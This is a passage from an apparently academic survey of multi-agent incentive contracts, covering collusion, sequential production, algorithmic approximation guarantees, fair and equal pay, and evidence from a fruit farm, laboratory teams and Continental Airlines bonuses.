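At δ = 0.9 the threshold is about 0.037. Some positive correlation is thus no longer enough to justify relative pay.

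The comparison favors relative pay because it assumes that the agents don't collude. With gamma = 0.04 and a bonus of 6.25, two salespeople with a δ of at least 0.67 can keep each other shirking by threatening to go back to work. Glover points out that they could also take turns, with one working each quarter while the other shirks to make the first look good. Each would then average 1.0 per quarter, compared with 0.25 if both always work. This requires almost no patience, because the one whose turn it is to shirk would gain nothing by working.

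Agents can also sustain cooperation in a relationship of limited length. Arya, Fellingham and Glover show in *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* that repeating a task can let a principal who sees only group performance offer weaker incentives. In the running example, suppose the job lasts two quarters. In the second quarter, the manufacturer has to offer the usual collective bonus of 4.17, which creates two equilibria, worth 0.50 and 0.17 to each salesperson. In the first quarter, a bonus of 3.125 is enough. A salesperson who shirked then would gain 0.25 immediately but lose 0.33 if the colleague responded by shirking in the second quarter. The worse equilibrium, which makes collective pay unattractive when the job lasts a single quarter, therefore helps to enforce effort in the first quarter here.

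### Work done in sequence

One agent can also respond to another within a single project if it starts later. Suppose both of the customer's offices have to agree, and the second salesperson sees whether the first has worked before deciding whether to work. The second needs the usual bonus of 4.17, and with that bonus works only if the first has worked. If the first shirks, the second therefore shirks too, and the chance of an order falls from 0.36 to 0.04. The first then needs a bonus of only 1/0.32 = 3.125 to work.

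The total cost falls from 3.0 to 2.63. *Co-location and Incentives* (Winter, 2006) points out a second advantage in a similar example. With a tiny increase in both bonuses, effort by both agents is the only equilibrium that doesn't rest on empty threats. Without this visibility, ruling out the bad equilibrium cost 6.0.

Winter allows for any pattern of who sees whose effort and proves that letting agents see more never makes incentives more expensive. Seeing someone's effort indirectly works as well as seeing it directly. If a third salesperson sees only the second, and the second sees the first, then shirking by the first still leads the second to shirk, and then the third. The cheapest pattern is therefore a chain, in which each agent sees the one before. For three salespeople who must all succeed, the bonuses are 4.81, 5.21 and 6.94, in the order in which they work. Together they cost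 3.66 on average, compared with 4.5 if nobody sees anyone.

Even a chance of being seen reduces the bonus an agent needs. If the second salesperson notices what the first is doing half the time, the first needs a bonus of 3.57, compared with 4.17 if the second never notices. An open-plan office can therefore strengthen incentives even if workers see one another's effort only some of the time.

*Optimal Incentives for Sequential Production* (Winter, 2024) also works out who should go first. People whose effort is more costly should start, because early positions need a smaller bonus for the same effort cost. If the two salespeople's costs were 1 and 2, the total would be 3.75 with the higher-cost one first and 4.13 in the opposite order. Tasks on which effort makes the most difference should come late, where fewer colleagues can react to shirking.

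This all depends on the efforts being complementary. If one office is enough for an order, the second salesperson has more reason to work after seeing the first shirk, so the first can leave the job to the second. Both then need a bonus of 6.25, as they did when neither could see the other. Fleckinger and colleagues also cite Philippe Jehiel's more general result that full transparency is usually not the best policy under moral hazard.

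For the same reason, Winter recommends seating people together by product instead of by function. Suppose a firm makes two products, each with an early and a late stage, and needs at least one product to succeed. Four workers each handle one stage, with the usual costs and probabilities. If the two workers on each product share a room, and the late-stage worker sees what the early-stage worker did, incentives cost 13.5 in total. If the firm instead pairs workers who do the same stage, incentives cost 15.4, because those workers are substitutes and gain nothing from watching each other.

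When agents work one after another, higher bonuses can reduce effort. Klor, Kube and colleagues (2014), in *Can Higher Bonuses Lead to Less Effort?*, call this incentive reversal and show that it can happen even if all agents are rational and care only about money. Suppose the manufacturer raises the first salesperson's bonus from 3.125 to 4 and the second's from 4.17 to 13. The second now works whether or not the first does, so the first no longer has to work to motivate the second. Shirking pays the first 0.48 and working only 0.44, so the first stops working.

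Working in sequence can also help teams without a principal. Fleckinger and colleagues credit Miller and Roland Strausz with showing that partners who see their predecessors' effort can choose efficient effort levels while sharing exactly what they produce. Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues (2025) study a chain in which each success gives other agents the chance to invest, and the agents divide the value they create. In their model, a simple sharing rule can support the investments that maximize expected welfare.

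### When to keep agents apart

The manufacturer can often influence how much her salespeople see of each other, and she should decide this together with how she pays them. The next table shows the rent per salesperson when she sees individual results and uses the cheapest suitable contract. The row for repeated contact assumes collective pay and δ = 0.9.

| What the agents can do | Gamma = −0.04 | Gamma = 0 | Gamma = 0.04 |
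|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because they have no contact | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Trade side payments without seeing effort | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| See effort and respond to it every quarter | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| See effort and make binding agreements | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| See effort and report it honestly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she can't count on honest reports, she has to choose between separate agents on relative pay and cooperating agents on collective pay. Fleckinger and colleagues find that cooperation is better if gamma is below p1(1 − p1) × p0/(1 + p0), which is the threshold for repeated contact with δ set to 1. In the running example this threshold is exactly 0.04, so the two arrangements tie in the last column, and she should put the salespeople together only if the correlation is lower. The threshold is lower if they expect to work together only briefly, falling to 0.022 at δ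 = 0.5.

Incentives work worst when the pay doesn't match the relationship between the agents. If salespeople on relative pay at gamma = 0.04 are friends, they may both shirk and collect 0.75 each. If the manufacturer offers 3.125 for joint success to salespeople who don't cooperate, both will shirk too. Collective pay is likely to suit a long-serving sales team in one store, while relative pay is likely to suit salespeople in distant cities who share a business cycle. When the manufacturer doesn't know how well her salespeople get on, and they are not very risk-averse, I expect independent pay to be worth its rent of 0.5, because it gives them nothing to gain from colluding and doesn't depend on their cooperation.

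## Computing contracts for many agents

A manufacturer deciding which of 30 salespeople to pay to work has more than a billion possible groups to choose from, and each additional salesperson doubles the number. A short formula gives the lowest bonuses that will get a given group to work. Choosing the group is hard because adding a salesperson can change how much the others' work is worth and, if the manufacturer sees only a joint result, how large their bonuses must be.

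Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Checking every group of agents takes longer than that. Many of the problems below are also NP-hard, so a fast exact algorithm for any of them would yield fast algorithms for thousands of other problems. Most experts believe no such algorithms exist. Researchers therefore look for fast algorithms that guarantee a fraction of the best possible profit. An algorithm with an approximation factor of 2, for example, guarantees at least half.

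A list of the expected reward from every group would be too long to write down, so algorithms look up only the entries they need. Feldman describes two kinds of lookup. A value query returns the expected reward if a given group works. A demand query takes a price for each agent and returns the group whose expected reward exceeds its total price by the most. Demand queries are more powerful but can be hard to answer.

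### When the principal sees individual results

If the manufacturer sees who succeeded, she can use independent pay, which costs 1.5 per salesperson in the running example, regardless of who else works. If her reward is the sum of the successes, she can decide separately whether to motivate each salesperson. The choice becomes difficult only when the value of one result depends on the others.

Castiglioni and colleagues study two classes of such rewards. Let g(x) be the reward from a list of results x. Returns are diminishing if, whenever the results in y are at least as good as those in x, any further improvement z satisfies

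g(x + z) − g(x) ≥ g(y + z) − g(y).

An extra sale is then worth less when sales are already high. Returns are increasing if the inequality is reversed, for example when larger volumes make production cheaper.

With increasing returns, it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction of the best profit, however small. The proof works even if all payments are zero, so the difficulty does not come from incentives. The principal may still have to choose which of several costless actions to recommend to each agent. For example, suppliers may be able to make different versions of a part with equal ease, but the versions have to fit together.

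The problem disappears under first-order stochastic dominance, a mild regularity condition requiring that a costlier action never makes an agent more likely to fall short of any given result. Working and shirking in the running example satisfy it, since effort raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6. Under this condition, the principal can find the exact optimum in polynomial time. More effort by one agent makes better results from the others more valuable and leaves the others' pay unchanged, so profit has increasing returns to effort, and fast algorithms exist for maximizing such functions.

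Diminishing returns are harder. For n agents, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/n of the best profit unless every NP-hard problem has a fast solution. The proof uses a classic problem about networks, which resembles hiring as many salespeople as possible without choosing two whose territories overlap. Castiglioni and colleagues nevertheless give a fast algorithm that, with high probability, earns at least

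(1 − 1/e)R − P − ε,

where R and P are the expected reward and pay under the best contract, and ε is as small as the principal likes. The factor 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, but it applies to the reward and not to the profit. If the best contract brings in 100 and pays out 30, the algorithm guarantees a profit of about 33 instead of 70. If the best contract pays out 70, the guarantee is worthless, although a profit of 30 is possible. The hopeless cases must therefore be ones in which the best contract pays out about 63 percent of the reward or more.

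Agents may also have private types, such as an effort cost that only they know. The principal can ask each agent to report its type, then draw a contract at random from a menu that makes honest reporting each agent's best choice, whatever the others report. The guarantees still hold, with an arbitrarily small additional loss. A best menu may not exist, because the principal can sometimes keep gaining by making a large payment larger and rarer. The algorithm's running time also depends on the number of possible type combinations. If 30 salespeople could each independently be one of two types, there would again be about a billion combinations.

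### When the principal sees only a joint result

In the combinatorial agency model, where pay depends only on whether the whole project succeeds, the price of an agent's effort depends on who else works. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Contracts*, study how to choose the group in this case. Let a successful project be worth 1, so that f(S) is both the chance of success and the expected reward if group S works. The smallest share of a success that gets agent i in S to work is again the agent's effort cost, c_i, divided by their marginal contribution, f(S) − f(S without i). The principal keeps what is left after paying all the shares, so her expected profit is

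g(S) = (1 − Σ c_i/[f(S) − f(S without i)]) f(S),

where the sum runs over the members of S. She wants the group with the highest g(S).

Suppose three salespeople, A, B and C, are seeking an order worth 20 from a customer, and effort costs each of them 1. One of the customer's managers will decide on the order, but nobody knows which. B can win over a group of managers that includes the decision-maker with probability 0.4, and C can win over a different group with the same probability. A can win over half of B's group, half of C's, and a few other managers who include the decision-maker with probability 0.1. If nobody works, there is no chance of an order.

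| Who works | Chance of an order | Bonuses | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 9.0 |
| B or C alone | 0.4 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| A with B or C | 0.7 | 3.33 for A, 5 for the other | 8.2 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 2.5 each | 12.0 |
| All three | 0.9 | 10 for A, 5 each for B and C | 0.0 |

The best team excludes A, even though A is the best agent to employ alone. A manufacturer who started with A and added others only if they raised her profit would stop at a profit of 9. If she could observe effort, she would employ all three and earn 15. With hidden effort, adding A to the other two raises expected revenue by 2 but eliminates her profit, because A needs a bonus of 10 and the others' bonuses double.

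Dütting and colleagues find good teams with a test that requires each member's marginal contribution m_i to be at least √(2c_i f(S)). Squaring and rearranging shows that member i's share of the reward, c_i/m_i, is at most m_i/(2f(S)). With diminishing returns, the marginal contributions add up to at most f(S), so the shares add up to at most one half and the principal keeps at least half the reward. In the example, with the order's value scaled to 1, effort costs 0.05. The team of B and C passes, since each contributes 0.4 and the threshold is 0.28. The group of three fails, with contributions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 against a threshold of 0.3.

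The algorithm guesses the best team's reward and uses it to set each agent a price proportional to the square root of the agent's cost. It then finds a group whose members contribute more than their prices and removes agents until the rest pass the test. Each step gives up some profit. With diminishing returns and value queries alone, the original guarantee was only 1/643 of the best profit. *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani, September 2026) improved this to 1/6.13 by guessing the best team's pay as well as its reward. *Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reached 1/2.311, or 43 percent.

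No algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best profit for every project with diminishing returns unless it makes exponentially many queries. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues construct projects in which a fifth of the agents form the best team, but an algorithm that makes fewer queries cannot find even half of that team. Missing those agents costs about 3 percent of the profit.

The next table shows how the guarantees depend on how efforts combine. The limits in the last column apply to fast algorithms, and some assume that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

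| Reward from a group | Guaranteed share of the best profit | What is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of fixed contributions (additive) | As close to 100 percent as desired | The exact optimum |
| The value of the best assignment of agents to slots | 43 percent | Shares arbitrarily close to 100 percent |
| Any reward with diminishing returns (submodular) | 43 percent | Shares arbitrarily close to 100 percent |
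| The best of several plans, with fixed contributions to each (XOS) | 0.5 percent, with demand queries | Any fixed share with value queries alone |
| Two groups together never achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone (subadditive) | On the order of 1/n | Better than the order of 1/√n |
| Increasing returns (supermodular) | None | Any fixed share |

The 0.5 percent figure comes from Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts*. The first row may be surprising, because with fixed contributions each agent needs the same share in any team. But the principal pays this share out of the whole team's reward, so hiring one agent leaves her less of what the others produce.

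Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani study many of the cases between additive rewards and general diminishing returns. When agents fill slots, removing one can set off a chain of reassignments, so an agent's marginal contribution depends on the entire team. This rules out guarantees arbitrarily close to the optimum. If the project can use only a limited number of agents from each category, the best team needs no surplus members. Each member then requires a fixed share, and the principal can get as close to the optimum as she likes. They also study ultra rewards, which allow some complementarity. These are easy to handle when a single agent chooses among many actions, but with many agents no fast algorithm has a useful guarantee.

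Unlike in the last row, the principal can find the exact optimum when she sees each agent's result, given increasing returns and the regularity condition. When she sees only the joint result, each agent's share depends on the whole team, and profit no longer has the convenient structure of the rewards.

### Budgets

An employer may also face a cap on bonuses. If the manufacturer in the example could promise at most 4 for an order, she couldn't afford B and C, who need 5 between them. She would settle for A, and her profit would fall from 12 to 9. Aharoni and colleagues show that fast algorithms can still guarantee a fixed fraction of the highest possible reward under a cap on the agents' total share or on their expected pay. The algorithms can do the same for profit if the cap on the total share is safely below 100 percent, since the principal then keeps a fixed part of every reward.

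A public employer might want to maximize welfare instead of profit. In the example, employing all three agents gives the highest welfare, 15, but leaves the principal with nothing. With diminishing returns, the best profit is at least a fifth of the highest welfare available from bonuses that total no more than the project's value, so an algorithm that does well for profit also does reasonably well for welfare. This fails for increasing returns, where the gap between the best profit and the highest welfare has no limit.

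Goel and Hann-Caruthers study a principal who has a fixed budget, sees each agent's result, and can't use leftover money for anything else. They prove that she should always divide the whole budget among the agents who succeed. Suppose she has a budget of 1 for two agents, and choosing a success probability p costs an agent p². If she promises each agent 0.5 for a success, both choose p = 0.25. If she pays each 0.5 only when both succeed, neither makes any effort. If she divides the whole budget equally among those who succeed, an agent who succeeds alone gets 1, and both choose p = 0.4.

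Goel and Hann-Caruthers show that it is enough to consider Luce contracts, which give each agent a weight and divide the budget among the successful agents in proportion to their weights. This simplifies the computation. A general contract for ten agents lists 10,240 payments, one for each agent and each possible set of successes. A Luce contract for ten agents takes only nine numbers, because only the ratios of the weights matter, though borderline cases also need a priority order.

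### Equal and fair pay

The cheapest bonuses can look unfair, because an agent whose effort matters less needs a larger one. In an example from *Fair Team Contracts*, effort costs each of two agents 1, but one raises the chance of success by 0.5 and the other by only 0.25. With an order worth 20, the more productive agent gets a bonus of 2 and the other gets 4.

Chen, Castiglioni and Li (2025), in *Fair Team Contracts*, call a contract fair if no agent would want to swap bonuses with another, given how the swap would change everyone's effort. In this example, the more productive agent, whose bonus is 2, would gain from swapping with the other, whose bonus is 4. The other agent would then stop working, which would lower the chance that bonuses are paid from three-quarters to a half, but a bonus of 4 half the time is worth more than a bonus of 2 three-quarters of the time. Raising the smaller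 bonus to 2.67 removes the envy. Chen and colleagues prove that, with diminishing returns, the best fair contract always has this form, with a common minimum bonus and larger bonuses only for agents who need more than the minimum to work.

| Contract | More productive agent | Less productive agent | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.00 | 4.00 | 10.5 |
| Fair | 2.67 | 4.00 | 10.0 |
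| Equal pay | 4.00 | 4.00 | 9.0 |

The best fair contract can earn at most about 1.445 times as much as the best equal-pay contract. With diminishing returns, a fast algorithm guarantees 24.9 percent of the best fair contract's profit.

Equal pay can earn the principal less than unrestricted pay. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ratio of unrestricted profit to equal-pay profit, in the worst case, grows in proportion to log n/log log n, where n is the number of agents. That expression less than doubles between a hundred agents and a million. Since fair contracts earn at most 1.445 times as much as equal pay, their worst-case loss relative to unrestricted pay grows at the same rate. In these comparisons, the principal can choose the equilibrium, so Winter's reason for paying identical agents differently, to rule out a bad equilibrium, doesn't apply.

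Equal pay makes the problem easier when contributions are additive. The principal can try each agent's minimum bonus as the common one and, for every team size, take the most productive agents willing to work for it. This method finds the exact optimum, while finding it with unrestricted pay is NP-hard. For more complicated rewards, equal pay is no easier to compute. Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues also find that if each agent can choose among many combinations of actions, no fixed fraction is achievable for XOS rewards, with or without equal pay.

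### Hiring before everyone has arrived

In the models so far, the principal knows all the candidates before making any offers. In *Online Multi-Agent Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2026) assume that agents arrive one by one and that each turns up with a known probability. The principal has to make each agent a final offer on arrival. The benchmark is a prophet who knows from the start which agents will arrive.

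Some loss is unavoidable, as the classical version of this problem shows, in which the principal can take only one candidate. Suppose the first is sure to come and would earn her 1, while the second would earn her 10 but has only a one-in-ten chance of coming. She expects 1 whether she takes the first or waits, while the prophet, who knows in advance whether the second will come, expects 1.9. As the second candidate becomes rarer and proportionally more valuable, the ratio of the prophet's expected profit to hers approaches 2. Dütting, Feldman and colleagues show that half of the prophet's profit is also the best possible guarantee for contracts when only the most productive working agent counts.

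They prove that some fixed fraction is possible whenever returns are diminishing. The principal sets a price for each agent in advance and hires an agent if they would add more than that price to the reward of the team hired so far, as long as the team's reward stays below a cap. She offers each hire twice the bonus needed to make them work in the team as it stands when they join. Later hires may make an earlier hire's effort less useful, but that agent stops working only if their contribution falls by more than half. The team therefore loses at most half of its reward to shirking.

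The agents must wait until hiring ends before deciding whether to work. If each must decide on arrival, without knowing who else will join, the principal cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best profit. Dütting, Feldman and colleagues also describe concurrent work in which the principal can dismiss earlier hires and sets the bonuses only once the team is final. She can then guarantee half of the best profit for additive rewards.

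### What to tell the agents

The principal often knows more than the agents about a project's prospects. Suppose effort raises a salesperson's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8 in good quarters but only to 0.4 in bad ones, and half of all quarters are good. Only the manufacturer knows which kind of quarter it is. If she doesn't tell the salesperson, he expects effort to give him a 0.6 chance of success, and the usual bonus of 2.5 costs her 1.5 on average. If she tells him, the bonus has to be 1.67 in good quarters and 5 in bad ones, which costs her 1.67 on average.

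Secrecy is therefore cheaper if she wants effort in every quarter. But if she reveals the state, she can stop paying for effort in bad quarters, when it adds little. If a success is worth 5, she earns 1.83 on average by revealing the state and 1.50 by keeping it secret. If a success is worth 10, she earns 4.33 by revealing it and 4.50 by keeping it secret. Secrecy earns her more only when a success is worth more than 8.33.

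*Transparency in Team Contracts* shows that with diminishing returns, a principal who always reveals what she knows earns at least three-quarters of what she could earn with the best combination of public announcements and bonuses, however many agents there are. Starting from the best team under secrecy, she can drop some of the agents who matter little in the current state. If an agent's contribution in that state is a fraction t of its average, keeping the agent requires 1/t times the usual bonus. If she keeps the agent with probability t, the average bonus is unchanged, and the expected loss is t(1 − t) times the agent's average contribution, or at most a quarter of it. The algorithm replaces these random choices with deterministic ones that do at least as well.

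The bound of three-quarters is tight for large teams in which a different agent is important in each state. With one agent, the principal keeps at least eight-ninths. If she uses the fast algorithm to choose the team after revealing the state, she can guarantee about 32 percent of the best profit.

When efforts are complements, full transparency can leave the principal with no profit. In the paper's example, two agents have effort costs of 2 and 4, and there are two equally likely states. If both agents know the state, the bonuses needed to make them work use up the entire reward in either state. If neither knows it, the principal keeps a profit of less than 0.01 on an expected reward of 7.33. The ratio of the profit without transparency to the profit with it is infinite because the latter is zero, but the difference is tiny, so the example doesn't show that a real employer would lose much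 by being open.

### What the guarantees mean for an employer

A guarantee of 43 percent means the algorithm achieves at least that much on the least favorable project, and it may do better on others. An employer with 20 candidates doesn't need an approximation algorithm, because a computer can check all of the roughly one million possible groups. These algorithms are more useful to an online platform with thousands of workers, or to anyone who has to make offers before knowing who else will apply.

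A bigger difficulty for most employers is that they can't answer a value query. They haven't tried every possible team, so the success probabilities are estimates, and the cheapest contract is very sensitive to errors in them. In the example with three salespeople, suppose B's effort adds 0.35 to the chance of an order instead of 0.4. A bonus of 2.5 is then worth only 0.875 to B, who stops working, and the expected profit falls from 12 to 6. Offering B and C 3 each would have kept both working, for an expected profit of 10.5. If the original estimate was right, the higher bonuses cost only 0.8 more on average. An employer may gain more from setting bonuses slightly above the estimated minimum than from using a better algorithm.

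Measuring individual results also helps, because what the employer must pay for each agent's effort then doesn't depend on the rest of the team. She therefore needs to know much less about how the agents interact. If the reward is the sum of the agents' results, she doesn't have to compare groups of agents at all.

For projects that fit none of these classes, she can use gradient-based methods. These start with a set of bonuses, predict how small changes would affect profit, and adjust all the bonuses in the direction that raises it. They can handle complicated models but are not guaranteed to find a good contract. Suppose both of a customer's offices have to agree to an order worth 30, and the two salespeople have the usual costs and probabilities. With no bonuses, the manufacturer earns 1.2. Small bonuses only lower her profit, because neither salesperson works for them, so a search that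 starts with no bonuses stops immediately. A search that starts from bonuses of 6 each would lower them step by step to 4.17 and reach the best profit, 7.8. These methods therefore need several starting points and must smooth out the jumps in profit that occur when an agent starts or stops working.

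## Evidence from workplaces, laboratories and language models

The bonuses calculated so far assume that agents care only about their own pay and effort. Experiments can test whether people respond to a given contract as the theory predicts, but they rarely test whether that contract is the cheapest. In a workplace, that would require knowing how much each worker dislikes effort and how closely the workers' luck is correlated. In theory, the choice between relative and collective pay depends on that correlation, but none of the workplace studies discussed here varied it. Laboratory researchers can set these values themselves, but their participants are often students who spend an hour or two choosing numbers on a screen.

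In workplace studies, a new pay scheme often also changes who takes the job and who watches whom, so output can rise for reasons other than the pay formula.

### Relative pay on a fruit farm

In the summer of 2002, a large British fruit farm switched its pickers from relative pay to piece rates. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005) found in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* that the average worker was at least 50 percent more productive under piece rates.

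Under the old scheme, the farm divided each worker's picking speed by the average speed in the field that day and multiplied the result by a standard wage. If everyone had picked twice as fast, nobody would have earned more. Under the new scheme, the farm announced a pay rate per kilogram each morning and kept to it.

Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul's earlier version, *Relative and Absolute Incentives* (2004), explains why selection cannot account for the increase. All 142 pickers in the sample worked under both schemes, and none knew of the change in advance. Selection can matter as much as effort. In a study by Edward Lazear that they cite, productivity among car windshield installers rose 44 percent after a move from fixed pay to piece rates, and about half of the gain came from turnover. The fruit farm's managers, tasks and technology also stayed the same, and picking quality did not fall.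 But the whole farm switched at once, so no comparison group shows how productivity would have changed over the summer without the switch.

Self-interest explains very little of the difference. A picker who speeds up also raises the average that the farm compares them with, but among 40 identical pickers this should lower effort by only about 1 percent. The pickers seem to have taken into account that working faster reduced their colleagues' pay. Their productivity fits a model in which the average worker gives everyone else's benefits half as much weight as their own.

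The same attitude would change the cost of the salespeople's contracts. In the next table, a considerate salesperson values each dollar paid to the other at 50 cents.

| Contract | Bonus if selfish | Bonus if considerate | Expected pay if considerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Relative | 6.25 | 25.00 | 6.00 |
| Collective | 4.17 | 2.78 | 1.00 |

Under relative pay, an agent who works cuts the colleague's chance of a bonus from 0.48 to 0.24, so a considerate agent needs a much larger reward to work. Under collective pay, working triples the colleague's chance, and concern for the colleague is enough to eliminate the rent. Fleckinger and colleagues likewise conclude that a strong taste for equality favors collective pay, while a desire for status favors relative pay.

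The pickers may instead have held back because they expected others to do the same in return. Under relative pay, they worked more slowly when more of their friends were in the field, especially in small groups, whereas under piece rates the presence of friends made no difference. They may have slowed down out of kindness to their friends, but friendship could also have made a tacit agreement easier to enforce.

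A second kind of fruit grows on shrubs tall enough to hide the pickers from one another, and relative pay did not lead workers to hold back when picking it. Bandiera and colleagues conclude that pure altruism cannot explain why workers held back on the first fruit, since altruistic workers would do so even when others could not see them. The result fits the prediction that agents who see each other's effort will collude against relative pay.

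The managers had chosen relative pay for the usual reason, to remove the effects of weather and field conditions. The piece rate kept much of this advantage because supervisors set it each day according to how fast they expected people to pick. This adjusts pay for the conditions that supervisors can foresee, but workers gain nothing that day by slowing down together.

### Contests with and without contact

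Clive Bull, Andrew Schotter and Keith Weigelt compared tournaments with piece rates in a laboratory experiment published in 1987. Participants chose a number to represent their effort, with higher numbers costing them more, and the computer added a random number to produce their output. Average effort was close to the theoretical prediction under both schemes, but individual choices varied far more in tournaments. One likely reason is that contestants have to guess what their rivals will do, while workers on a piece rate need only consider their own costs and benefits. An employer could therefore find a tournament less reliable than a piece rate even if average effort were the same.

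In *Performance Pay and Teachers' Effort, Productivity, and Grading Ethics* (2009), Victor Lavy studied a tournament among Israeli high-school teachers. Teachers competed for cash bonuses based on their pupils' final exam results, relative to what the pupils' backgrounds predicted. More pupils took the exams, and more of them passed. Lavy found no sign that teachers had inflated grades. The comparison was with teachers who were offered no bonus, so the study shows that teachers responded to the contest, but not that ranking them worked better than paying each for their own pupils' results. Teachers competed within their subject across many schools, so most had little opportunity to sabotage their rivals.

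Colleagues who work side by side have more opportunity to sabotage each other. In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011), Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch let laboratory contestants pay to reduce each other's output. Sabotage increased as the gap between the prizes widened, as the theory predicts. The experiment offered sabotage as an explicit option with a known price, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of how common sabotage is in offices.

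Competition can also reduce help between workers. *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams* (Dutcher, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants with different abilities could help one another. Competitive bonuses generally produced worse results than noncompetitive ones, and making the bonus larger did not raise effort enough to make up for the lost help. Together with Lavy's result, this suggests that an employer should ask whether the contestants can affect one another's work before setting up a contest.

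### Laboratory teams

Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, compared several ways of paying a team in an experiment with 408 students at New York University. In the group schemes, six students formed a team and each chose an effort e between 0 and 100, at a cost of e²/100. The team's output was the sum of their efforts plus a random number between −40 and 40, and each unit sold for 1.5. Members saw only the team's output. Each team played 25 rounds under one scheme and 25 under another.

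Efficiency required an effort of 75 from each student. For each scheme, the next table gives the equilibrium that the researchers compared with actual behavior. In two of the schemes, the experimenters checked individuals at random.

| Scheme | Predicted effort | Expected payoff per person |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing of revenue | 12.5 | 17.2 |
| Sharing only if output reaches 450 | 75 | 3.5 |
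| Two competing teams | 75 | 56.2 |
| Individual checks, 70 percent of the time | 75 | 56.3 |
| Individual checks, 30 percent of the time | 0 | 84.3 |

Under equal sharing, average effort fell from 34.9 in the first round to 18.6 in the last. Free-riding developed gradually, and even in the last round the students put in about 50% more effort than predicted for self-interested people. Results from only the first few rounds would have made the scheme look much better than it was.

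The output target is a version of Holmström's group penalty. If output fell short of 450, each student received only about 1.1. Effort usually collapsed after a team had missed the target several times. This is understandable, because even if everybody made the efficient effort, bad luck would make the team miss about half the time. A student who gave up would still get 1.1, not much less than the 3.5 from working. Nalbantian and Schotter also tried a lower target and a version without luck, but competing teams still did better. So the failure wasn't due only to a poor choice of numbers, and it supports the warning that an efficient equilibrium is of little use if agents doubt one another.

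In the competing teams, members shared their own team's revenue, and the losing team also paid the winning team 360. This produced higher average output than any of the targets, and output varied less between teams than under most of the targets. Average output stayed below 300 in the last five rounds, compared with an efficient level of 450. The scheme combines relative pay between teams with collective pay inside each team, so teammates have no reason to sabotage each other.

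A team's history affected its later performance. Teams that had ended revenue sharing with an average effort below 10 started the next scheme about 19 points lower than teams that had ended between 30 and 40. Bad experience may have destroyed trust, or the low-effort teams may have contained less cooperative people. Changing the order of the schemes gives better evidence. Teams that began with a target or a competition generally worked harder under it than teams that came to it after revenue sharing.

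Individual checks worked only when they were frequent. A student caught supplying effort below 75 received 18.75 instead of 112.5, which made shirking unprofitable if the chance of a check exceeded 60 percent. Median effort was at the efficient level when the chance was 70 percent, but students who had previously faced frequent checks supplied almost no effort when it was 30 percent. Only 30 students took part in this comparison.

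Not every laboratory partnership shows the same decline. In *Partnerships, Imperfect Monitoring and Outside Options* (2012), Crosetto, Gaudeul and Riener paired participants who could see whether a joint project succeeded but not how much effort their partner had made. In one version, success was worth 24 to one partner and 16 to the other. The efficient total effort was 18.2, which gave a 91 percent chance of success. Self-interested partners would supply a total of only 6.5, all from the partner with more to gain, and would succeed 55 percent of the time.

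The participants did not change their effort when their beliefs about their partner's effort changed. This is hard to reconcile with either free-riding or the common idea that people match what others contribute. The larger problem was that they left the partnership for private projects too often, even when they expected their partner to do enough to make staying worthwhile. Making the private projects more attractive therefore lowered total welfare. A study only of people who stay in a team would miss this loss.

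Some experimental evidence is more favorable to shared rewards. *Can Group-Incentives Without Participation Survive the Free-Rider Problem?* compares two group schemes with a flat wage for an unpleasant task. Performance was higher under both group schemes and stayed higher, with no evidence of free-riding. But a flat wage gives people no financial reason to work, so even a weak group incentive should do better.

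In *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers*, Freeman, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test, in which participants worked on separate tasks and the experimenters could identify each person's contribution. Teams produced more under equal sharing than under individual piece rates or a winner-take-all contest. This contradicts the standard theory, which predicts that sharing weakens the incentive to work. One possible explanation is that participants, particularly the less able ones, did not want to let their teammates down. The decline in Nalbantian and Schotter's teams suggests that this motive may be weaker in an everyday job than in a short experiment.

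### Team bonuses at work

In February 1995, Continental Airlines began offering all 35,000 of its hourly employees a monthly bonus if the company met a performance target. Aviation Week reported in *Continental* that the target was to rank fifth or better in on-time arrivals, and that the first bonus was $65 each, or $2.3 million in total. If an employee's effort raised the chance of the bonus by one in 35,000, it would add about a fifth of a cent to that employee's expected pay. Free-riding theory predicts that almost nobody would respond.

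Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, nevertheless found that the scheme raised performance. An earlier version from 2000 describes a comparison between airports where workers were eligible for the bonus and airports where they were not. This controls for changes that affected the whole airline equally, but it does not fully rule out that the airline's own staff responded differently from ineligible workers to the new management's other reforms.

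Knez and Simester attribute the success to autonomous work groups, whose members could watch each other. Peer pressure may well have mattered, but the money alone doesn't explain why employees would pressure each other. In a group of 20, one member's effort would be worth about 4 cents to the whole group under the same assumption. The bonus may have worked partly by making punctuality a common goal, or by making it acceptable to complain about a colleague who caused delays. A late departure can also disrupt other flights, so one employee's effort may have mattered more than one part in 35,000.

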